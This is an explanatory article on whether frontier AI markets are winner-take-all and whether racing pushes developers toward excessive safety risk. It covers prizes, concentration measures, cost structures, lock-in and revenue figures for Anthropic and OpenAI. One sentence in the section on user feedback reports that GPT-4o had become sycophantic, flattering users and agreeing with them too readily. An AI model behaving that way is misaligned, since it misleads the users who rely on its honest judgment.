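# Winner-take-all AI markets and developers' risk-taking

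## What do "winner-take-all" and "excessive risk" mean here?

In a winner-take-all market, small differences in rank bring large differences in reward, so the first firm gets nearly everything. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to explain the incomes of star musicians, athletes and chief executives. It now often comes up in arguments that competition in artificial intelligence is dangerous. If the company with the best AI system will earn vastly more than the runner-up, every competitor has a reason to hurry, and hurrying may lead companies to take risks whose harms fall on other people.

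*Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of combining specialised language models, gives a typical version of the worry, which is that developers rush to release models because they expect whoever builds the most capable general-purpose one to capture the vast majority of the market. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, write that racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. "Winner-take-all" and "excessive risk" each cover several different things, so testing the worry requires separating them.

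The companies in question are frontier developers, firms that train AI models at or near the best capability available. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

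### Small differences, large rewards

Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, Rosen began by puzzling over why top comedians, classical musicians and economists earn enormous sums while those in the second rank earn far less, although most of the audience could barely tell them apart.

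Rosen's explanation requires two conditions. First, quantity must be a poor substitute for quality, as hearing ten passable sopranos does not add up to hearing one great one. Second, a single seller must be able to serve a huge audience without costs rising in proportion. Economists distinguish fixed cost, which a firm must spend before the first sale, from marginal cost, the cost of each further sale. A recording has a substantial fixed cost and a tiny marginal cost, so nearly every listener can have the singer they like best, and a slight advantage in quality determines who earns most of the money. Before recording, the best soprano could fill only so many halls, which left work for thousands of others.

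Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the idea beyond the performing arts in their book *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). Their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* contrasts winner-take-all markets with piecework. A pieceworker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100, whereas in a winner-take-all market an equally small difference in performance can lead to a very large difference in pay.

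Winner-take-all markets usually have two features, according to Frank in *Being Rich Doesn't Mean You're More Hardworking* (2016). First, rewards depend more on relative than on absolute performance. For example, the tennis player Steffi Graf earned considerably more in the year after her rival Monica Seles had to leave the tour, though Graf's own play had hardly changed. Second, the rewards go to a few people at the top.

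Firms can be the contestants too. Pianos were once so expensive to ship that makers were scattered across the country, each serving its own region. As canals, railways and roads cut the cost of transport, makers with a slight edge took most of the industry's income, and only a handful survive worldwide. Tax software followed the same pattern. Frank (2007), in *Falling Behind*, testimony to the US Congress, observed that Intuit's TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals, but its developer earned enormously more. Frank offers these cases as illustrations and does not measure how much better the winners were, so they are stronger evidence of the pattern than of its cause.

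Frank and Cook's label covers markets where only one firm survives as well as those where a handful do, as in piano making, but the difference matters a good deal for AI. In a winner-take-most market, the milder case, two or three firms share most of the profit. The big loss of profit may then come from dropping from third place to fourth, with little separating first from second. A firm in such a market has much more reason to fear falling out of the leading group than finishing second.

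### Market share, profit and the prize

A high market share, a high profit and a large gap between first and second place can occur separately, though people often treat them as one fact.

A firm can have a high market share and still make little profit. Suppose it makes 70 percent of all sales, but its rivals' products are so similar that customers buy whichever is cheapest. The price then falls towards marginal cost, and the firm may never earn back its fixed cost. Commoditisation means that products become so alike that price competition removes most of the profit. Open-weight models could cause this in AI, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to the same model.

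High profits can also exist without any gap. If two firms each earn $20 billion a year and would keep doing so whichever had the better product, neither gains anything by overtaking the other.

A firm's incentive to race depends on the gap between what it gets by finishing first and what it gets by finishing behind. This gap is the prize, and it can be large even when the winner's profit is modest. Suppose two firms each spend $10 billion on development, after which the winner takes in $13 billion and the loser nothing. The winner makes a profit of $3 billion and the loser loses $10 billion, so the prize is $13 billion.

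The usual measure of concentration looks only at shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares in percent. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. American competition agencies generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. But a high HHI is poor evidence of a large prize. Two firms with half the market each score 5,000, well above the 3,800 of the example, even though first and second place get the same share.

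The answer also depends on what is counted. Shares are usually shares of revenue, as ProMarket (2024) explains, but an analyst of AI might count users or models instead. The index is only about 490 when based on the number of frontier models each organisation produced in 2025, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain.

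### Holding a monopoly and fighting for one

Frank's piano makers were local monopolists while high shipping costs kept competitors away. When transport became cheap, they had to compete for a much bigger market, and many of them went out of business. The eventual winners may have ended up as comfortable as the old local makers, but the years of competition in between were much harder.

A firm that holds a monopoly and a firm competing for one have different reasons to take risks. A monopolist with no challenger in sight can wait. It must weigh the benefit of earning its profits somewhat sooner against the risk to its franchise value, the future profit an established firm would lose if it failed. A firm still competing for the monopoly weighs the same things, but each month it saves also improves its chance of beating its rivals.

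Fudenberg and Koh (2026) formalize this in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms push a technology forward, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. In every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing its own plan), the competing firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would before stopping. This can happen even when the firms are patient and risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average payoff. The result assumes that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's own proportional gain from progress, so it does not cover firms that are discouraged when a rival pulls ahead.

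Frank made a similar argument about ordinary careers in an essay for The American Prospect, written before the 1995 book appeared. He argued that winner-take-all markets attract too many contestants because each entrant ignores how joining lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Those who enter then spend heavily to get ahead of one another. His standard example is anabolic steroids, which carry serious long-term health risks and don't improve anyone's ranking once every athlete takes them. Frank and Cook call rules that limit this kind of competition, such as a steroid ban, "positional arms control". The athletes mostly damage their own health, but in the AI case much of the damage might fall on people who never entered the contest.

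### Financial risk and safety risk

Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion for data centres, but demand is weak. Its shareholders lose their stakes, and its lenders may not get all their money back. This financial risk falls mainly on investors, who chose to take it and could ask for a return that compensated for it, though very large losses can spread from lenders to the wider economy.

Now suppose the developer cuts a month of safety testing, and criminals use the released model to break into hospital computers. This is a safety risk, and most of the damage is external harm, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm that caused it. The hospital's patients did not invest in the developer and may never have used its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists external harm among the market failures in AI, and adds that private firms have less incentive to invest in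 safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Limited liability is the rule that a firm and its owners cannot lose more than they have put in, whatever harm they cause. It widens the gap between what a firm risks and what others risk. A company worth $100 billion that does $1,000 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

The most serious scenarios involve a shared hazard, the chance of a disaster that one developer causes and all developers suffer. The disaster in *Racing to Ruin* is of this kind, with loss of control over an AI system as the starkest example. Each developer has some reason to be careful, because it would suffer too. But it bears all the disadvantages of its own caution and only part of the harm from a disaster.

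The same company can take big risks with its investors' money and be careful about safety, or the other way round. Evidence that big prizes make people gamble with money is relevant to AI safety, but it does not show that big prizes make firms skip safety tests.

### Excessive compared with what?

Any company that releases a useful product takes some risk, so "excessive" has to be defined relative to a benchmark, and two are in use. The joint-profit benchmark is the choice that would maximise the firms' combined profit. The social benchmark is the choice that would be best counting the benefits and harms to everyone.

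An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Two developers are worth $100 billion each. One could earn an extra $10 billion by skipping some testing and releasing a model early, with half of that coming from new profit and half taken from its rival. Customers would gain $6 billion from having the model sooner. The early release would also add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both developers and cost outsiders $1,000 billion.

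| Whose gains and losses count | Gain ($ billion) | Expected loss ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that releases early | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Both developers together | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Everyone | 11 | 24 | −13 |

The developer goes ahead. A cartel of the two would also go ahead, though only narrowly, because it would ignore the $20 billion of expected losses to outsiders. The risk is acceptable by the joint-profit benchmark but far too large by the social benchmark.

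The social benchmark is often more cautious than the pair's, but not always. If the entire $10 billion came from the rival, the pair would lose $4 billion from the release and would prefer to wait. If customers also gained $30 billion instead of $6 billion, the release would leave society $6 billion better off, so the social benchmark would favor it.

Economists who model AI races often use the joint-profit benchmark, which is easier to calculate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing developers with developers under a common rule. The rule sets the same research share (the fraction of computing power used to make models more capable) for all of them, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Gan notes that this is not a social optimum, since it leaves out customers' benefits and outsiders' losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating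 against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that disaster matters to firms only through lost profits, and note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took some account of the wider losses. When a model of this type implies that developers go too fast, it usually means that they go faster than is best for them as a group.

### The argument in four links

With these terms the argument about AI has four links:

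1. A few firms will dominate frontier AI.
2. First place will pay much more than second place.
3. Payoffs of that shape make firms choose more risk.
4. The risk they choose exceeds the benchmark.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Frontier AI might stay crowded, with new developers replacing those that drop out, even if the current leader earns far more than the rest. A few firms might dominate but split the profits evenly, or compete them away, so that their ranking hardly matters. A large prize might make firms more careful if customers leave a developer after a serious accident, or if the leader has a lot of franchise value to protect. And firms might take more risk because of the prize without taking too much, if the public benefits of faster progress outweigh the added danger.

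The last link can also hold without the other three. A monopolist with no rival and no prize left to win could still take risk above the social benchmark, because outsiders would bear part of the damage.

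## Do the costs of building AI favour a few firms?

Frontier AI, like the recordings in Rosen's theory, has a high fixed cost and a much lower marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this cost structure, together with shortages of chips, data and skilled people, pushes the industry towards a few firms. They wrote when competition was fierce and did not treat concentration as certain.

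### Building a model and running it

Korinek and Vipra distinguish three kinds of cost. Pre-training, in which a developer builds a general-purpose model from a vast body of text, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference, which is running the model to answer customers' requests, is the marginal cost.

One pre-trained model can copyedit, plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so its developer can recover a single fixed cost from customers in many industries. Economists call this an economy of scope. A firm that trains a model from scratch for hospitals alone must recover its costs from far fewer buyers.

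How much an extra customer lowers a firm's average cost depends on how its fixed and marginal costs compare. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, reject the case for concentration in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, a figure they call speculative, and the yearly cost of serving ChatGPT's users at something like $5 billion. On those numbers, doubling the customer base would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $11 billion and cut the cost per customer by only about 8 percent. A record company that doubled its sales would cut its cost per customer by much more. So AI has economies of scale, but they are smaller than the comparison with recordings or ordinary software suggests, unless the fixed cost is much larger than the cost of one training run.

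Public figures for training costs are patchy and mostly old. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Korinek and Vipra cite Epoch AI's estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, from the same year, cost $130 million. They warn that such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out earlier trial runs. They also cite a finding that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. If that growth had continued from Gemini Ultra, the most expensive training run of 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion, but this is an extrapolation, not a reported price.

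Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expect about $700 billion of capital spending between them in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University. Firms use data centres and chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a single model. But it gives an idea of how much a newcomer would have to spend to match the largest firms' computing power.

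### Chips, data, people and cloud contracts

A newcomer with enough money still has to obtain chips, engineers and data. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which most developers use to train their models. Engineers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful, so firms that already own chips can hire more easily, and a newcomer has to pay more to lure people away. High-quality public text is running out, and many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, which favours firms such as Google and Meta that hold large private stores of data.

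xAI's history suggests that these shortages make entry more expensive but don't prevent it. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three of a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend the money, though few founders can spend as much as Musk.

The data shortage looks like the weakest of these barriers. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models generate. In effect, this replaces data with computing power. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls regulators' worries about control over data unjustified and overstated. Mercatus is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, but the rapid entry of new developers supports its view on public training data.

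Contracts with cloud companies are harder to judge. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing, while also building its own models. A supplier in that position could withhold computing power from its customer. But these ties can loosen, and by February 2026 Amazon, a major rival of Microsoft in cloud computing, was also investing in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round that Goldstein and Salib cite.

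The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud companies are best placed to win whatever happens to particular AI products, because developers need ever more computing power. If that's right, a cloud company would be better off with several developers bidding for its data centres than with a single surviving one, and the concentrated profits would go to cloud companies rather than developers.

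### Why a growing market may not make room for more firms

Suppose buyers of frontier AI pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $12 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. At most five developers can break even. If the market doubles and the cost of staying at the frontier does not change, up to ten can break even. But if rivalry doubles that cost too, the maximum is still five.

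| Buyers' payments above serving costs ($ billion a year) | Cost of staying at the frontier, per developer ($ billion a year) | Most developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 120 | 12 | 10 |
| 120 | 24 | 5 |

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained why costs might rise as a market grows. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient salt works, and Sutton called these exogenous. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, and spending more makes buyers prefer their product. Advertising and research are the main examples.

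In the $120 billion market, for example, ten developers each collect $12 billion above their serving costs and spend all of it. Suppose one of them spends twice as much as its rivals and builds a model good enough to win a quarter of the market. It collects $30 billion, spends $24 billion and makes $6 billion. The other nine share the remaining $90 billion, so each collects $10 billion and loses $2 billion. They have to match the leader's spending or leave, and once every remaining developer spends $24 billion, the market can support only five.

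In the $60 billion market, the same move would have failed because a quarter of that market is worth only $15 billion. The extra spending became worthwhile because the market grew.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, the lowest concentration he observed fell as markets grew relative to the cost of a factory. Heavily advertised industries, such as frozen food, stayed concentrated even in large markets.

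AI appears to meet Sutton's conditions. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with the computing power used to train it, so a developer can be unusually confident that spending more will improve its model. OpenAI has repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival's model displaced its own at the top of the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra describe the same tension without Sutton's mechanism, arguing that rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They could not say whether costs or the market would grow faster. In Sutton's theory, costs and market size are linked, so waiting for the market to outgrow its costs may not make room for more developers.

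Goldstein and Salib think the fixed costs are too small to matter. They expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. After $5 billion for serving users, that would leave enough for eight $1 billion training runs. Yet frontier developers lose money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to heavy spending on research and growth. In Sutton's theory, research spending is the cost that matters, because a developer that stopped it would soon fall behind. Goldstein and Salib's comparison therefore leaves out much of the cost of staying at the frontier.

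Sutton's theory allows for markets where heavy research spending doesn't lead to dominance by a few firms. His later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), examines flowmeters, instruments that measure how fast a fluid moves through a pipe. Their makers do a lot of research, but a meter suited to one use is often a poor fit for another, so a firm that outspends its rivals on one design wins only a small part of the market. The same would hold for AI if customers wanted very different models, or if many of them were content with one that was good enough.

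### Does feedback from users protect the leader?

Concentrated digital markets often began with years of competition. According to Korinek and Vipra, a first mover typically attracted many rivals, all of them lost money for a long time, and a shake-out left one or a few firms earning monopoly profits. The large number of competing AI developers today is therefore weak evidence against concentration later. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, likewise see strong competition now but a danger that a handful of companies will stifle it.

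But some of the forces behind those earlier shake-outs are weaker in AI. One is the network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. Facebook has a strong network effect because people join to reach the people already there. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a stranger signs up. A developer might create a network effect by running a marketplace for applications, as OpenAI tried with its customised versions of ChatGPT, but this would work only if users cared more about the marketplace than the model.

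Feedback from user data is a more plausible advantage. More users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Whether a lead grows this way depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines.

Suppose a leader has 100 million useful conversations, a follower has 10 million, and each tenfold increase in data adds one point of quality, so the leader is one point ahead. If both double their data, each gains 0.3 points and the gap stays the same, even though the leader collected ten times as much new data. The follower would catch up if returns fell faster than this, and the gap would widen only if they fell more slowly. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Korinek and Vipra summarise, shows that learning from data can favour the follower when returns fall quickly enough.

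*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a firm can learn from its customers. It may pool what it learns from all of them, which improves the product for everyone, or it may learn from one customer's repeated use, as when an assistant becomes familiar with a company's projects. The second kind of learning improves the product for that customer only, so it discourages the customer from leaving but gives the developer no head start in winning new ones. *Data-enabled learning*, a separate article by Hagiu and Wright for the consultancy Oxera, concludes that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

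Developers have also changed how they improve models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that good practice environments now matter far more than records of users' chats, and that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. They cite OpenAI's finding in 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. They concede that user data could become important again as AI learns physical trades, where much of the practice would have to happen in the real world.

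Practice environments weaken the case that data advantages snowball, because a developer that trains its AI in them no longer needs a billion users. But they cost money to build, so small firms still have another fixed cost to cover.

There is little direct evidence for or against user data being a cause of concentration in AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, which tends to oppose intervention in technology markets, notes that few empirical studies have examined data network effects. So there is little reason to treat user data as a main cause, though nobody has ruled it out.

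### Switching costs and know-how

Some evidence suggests that users tend not to switch AI providers. In November 2024 the top four developers' models were close to equal, and users preferred OpenAI's to the fourth-ranked one in about 58 percent of comparisons. Yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its first-mover advantage. Brand and habit probably explain much of that advantage, since a person can open another chatbot in seconds.

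Business customers face bigger obstacles to switching models. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, known as a deployer, writes instructions for the model, connects its data and learns where the model fails. Fideres, an economic consultancy, warns that as these investments accumulate, a competing model has to be dramatically better to justify a switch. It also acknowledges that AI tools could weaken this lock-in. A model that writes software well can presumably rewrite many of the connections to work with a competing model.

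Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse how a developer might exploit this know-how. In their model, an established developer first chooses its fee and how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it provides for adapting its AI model. A deployer then adapts the AI model for its own users. Later a rival developer arrives, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

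Published tools make the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of them also work with the rival's model. In the basic version of the theory, experience with the established model doesn't help a deployer adapt the rival's. Suppose an experienced deployer could adapt the established developer's next model for $3 million but would need $8 million to adapt the rival's. The rival must then offer at least $5 million in better quality or lower fees to win the deployer. If published tools cut the cost of adapting the rival's model to $5 million, the rival needs to offer only $2 million.

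The developer's best strategy changes with the value of experience:

- When experience matters little, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee while it can and accepts that the deployer will leave.
- When experience matters more, the developer keeps the fee high but holds back information to make leaving costlier.
- When experience matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and builds up know-how. It can then afford to be more open, because the know-how keeps the deployer in place.

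Openness therefore falls and then rises as know-how becomes more valuable, under the conditions that Xu and colleagues specify. This means that an open developer may still have customers who would find it hard to leave, and that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that can no longer keep the deployer has no reason to offer a low introductory fee, so it raises the fee, and the deployer invests less in adaptation at the start. This harm can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model.

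The theory explains how lock-in would work but not how strong it would be. One of the paper's examples suggests that it may be modest for some deployers. Cursor, a programming tool, combines models from several developers, so its maker already knows how to use more than one.

### How cheaply can a follower catch up?

The best argument against concentration is that matching an existing model gets cheaper quickly. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. They compare this with the nineteenth-century railway monopolies. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a second line beside the first a few years later for a small fraction of the price.

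Combining this estimate with the tripling of frontier spending each year gives a rough idea of how much a follower saves.

| How far behind the frontier | Approximate training cost, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 58% |
| 6 months | 34% |
| 12 months | 11% |
| 24 months | 1% |

Both trends come from data that mostly predate 2024, so the percentages are only illustrative. DeepSeek's V3 model is a well-known case that fits the trends reasonably well. It came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and was much better. If costs had halved every eight months, GPT-4's $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million by then. DeepSeek reported a cost of just over $5 million for V3, excluding earlier research and experiments.

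Followers can save even more by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's and Meta's open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The smaller models acquired some of R1's skill at reasoning without repeating its training. But a leader can restrict access to its model or hide the model's reasoning, and a developer that only copies has no obvious way to overtake the leader.

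Open weights remove the fixed cost of training for everyone but the original developer. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a paper from the University of Florida, says that open models substantially lower barriers to entry.

Customers who use several models weaken the leader in a different way. Goldstein and Salib note that one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming, and that people find different chatbots pleasant. Many customers may be happy to pay two developers indefinitely. As with Sutton's flowmeters, a developer that outspends its rivals then gains fewer customers than it would if everybody wanted the same thing.

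All this makes it cheap to build a model that is a year behind the frontier, but it helps much less at the frontier itself, where costs keep rising. How much these costs favour a few firms therefore depends largely on how many customers will pay extra for the newest model. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI use but only about 4 percent of the revenue, according to a Mozilla report cited by Tech Policy Press. This suggests a crowded, low-priced market behind the frontier and a much more lucrative one close to it, although customers also pay for closed models' brand and convenience. Sutton's theory would apply mainly to the market close to the frontier.

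### Can followers turn a good model into a business?

In May 2023 a leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against open-source developers. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj agree that patents and secrecy won't keep competitors out for long. They still expect a highly concentrated industry, because an innovator also needs complementary assets, the things that turn know-how into a product people will pay for.

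Azoulay and colleagues name six assets that can help large AI firms stay dominant: computing facilities, the capacity to serve models to customers, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from users. Synthetic insulin shows how such assets can matter more than secrets. Important patents expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through their brands and distribution. Azoulay and colleagues expect something similar in AI, with newcomers building applications on models that a few large firms control.

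Some of the six assets are more convincing barriers than others. The evidence on data suggests that user feedback is of doubtful value. Computing facilities and the means to serve hundreds of millions of people are much harder to copy, and open weights provide neither. Safety procedures are the most awkward asset for policy, because if regulators imposed strict safety requirements, large firms that already had the staff and systems could meet them more easily than newcomers could. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to Europe's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

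They thought the best hope for competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to weaken the others. Meta was the obvious candidate because its main business was selling advertising, which free models did not undercut. But Xu and colleagues report that in April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

Open-weight models did not disappear as a result. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Alibaba charges customers to run these models on its own cloud, so giving them away can bring in business. Open weights have depended less on one company than Azoulay and colleagues feared, but they still depend on a few large companies that earn their money from something else and could change their minds, as Meta did.

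### What a financial bust would do

The limit of five developers in the earlier example applies only to firms that must break even. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta paid for much of the AI boom with profits from their other businesses (Fortune, 2026), while investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise the money they needed from share offerings and Middle Eastern wealth funds. As long as capital is plentiful, the industry can have more developers than its customers will eventually support.

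Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. In the biggest boom, in the early 1870s, yearly construction spending reached nearly 5 percent of the American economy.

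A bust would not necessarily change how many developers the market can support. If it halved both the market and the cost of keeping up, there would still be room for 30 ÷ 6 = 5 developers in the example. But it would change which firms survived, because a developer with a good model and no cash could fail while a weaker one with a rich parent company carried on.

Smaller versions of this have already happened without a bust. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the start-ups recognised how few developers the market could support.

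A bust might not entrench today's leaders. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, expects consolidation after a crash but suggests that research on open-weight models could survive it and support later innovation. A model that people have already downloaded still works after its maker goes bankrupt. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* notes that newcomers quickly replaced many of the firms that dominated the early railways, telegraph and telephone. It says it would take a miracle for all of today's largest technology companies and AI start-ups to still exist in a decade or so.

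Still, an industry can lose its early leaders and remain concentrated. One company, AT&T, dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century.

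## How concentrated is the market for AI models now?

Many more companies sell AI models than three years ago, but a few still collect most of the revenue. How concentrated the market looks depends on both what one counts and which products one treats as a single market.

### More developers, most of them giving their models away

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a count of developers in its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. It looked at the best performance a buyer could get at each price, which it calls the AI Economic Frontier. Suppose one model scores 90 on benchmark tests and costs $10 for a given amount of use, a second scores 70 and costs $1, and a third scores 60 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because the second is better and costs half as much.

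The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and places there last only a few months. The eight include large technology companies and specialised AI firms, from both the United States and China. A cheap model of middling quality can be on the frontier, so the eight developers don't necessarily have equally good models. The measure also uses prices and test scores, so it shows what is on sale but not what people buy. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, but many may have hardly any customers. The OECD acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

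*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of actual use. Most came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models, and some came from Microsoft's cloud. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models. During 2025 the number of developers with a model on OpenRouter nearly doubled, from 43 to 85. Almost all the newcomers released open-weight models. The number of developers selling closed models stayed at ten from April onwards.

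The price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Closed models got cheaper mostly through new releases that did the same work for less, since developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The average price customers paid barely changed, because many switched to better models as these came out. The OECD's broader price index, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

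Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs were falling this quickly would probably cut its prices too, though by less.

### An HHI built on uncertain shares

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8. In Du's data, OpenAI's share drops from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

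Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using an older American scale that applied the label to readings from 1,500 to 2,500. The 2023 merger guidelines set the current threshold for "highly concentrated" at 1,800, and all five of Du's readings, including the latest, are above it. The label matters because Du goes on to argue that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

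A bigger problem is that Du estimated the shares from proxies, without transaction data, and does not name a source for them. OpenAI's 34 percent contributes 34² = 1,156 of the 2,086 points. If its true share were 25 percent, it would contribute 625. DeepSeek's 13 percent also looks more like a share of usage than of revenue, since all open models together earn about 4 percent of revenue by the Mozilla estimate.

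The direction of change is believable because both the OECD and Demirer et al. also found more developers competing. The estimate of the exact level in 2026 is little better than a guess.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue is a better guide to the size of the prize than usage is, and more revenue data has been available since autumn 2026. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it offered shares to the public. Nolan (2026) describes an amended filing containing its third-quarter figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, but the press obtained the results it gave investors on a call in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the revenue figure. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the losses in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*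 (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| The same, as a share of revenue | +15% | −109% |
| Operating result after stock pay | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |

The adjusted results leave out pay in shares, which cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the quarter. Anthropic's adjusted result also leaves out about $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. With these costs included, Anthropic made a small loss, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It said the loss came mainly from expensive computing power bought on short contracts.

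The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of sales in some channels. If a customer paid a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

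Annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year, is even less reliable. In October OpenAI put its figure at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

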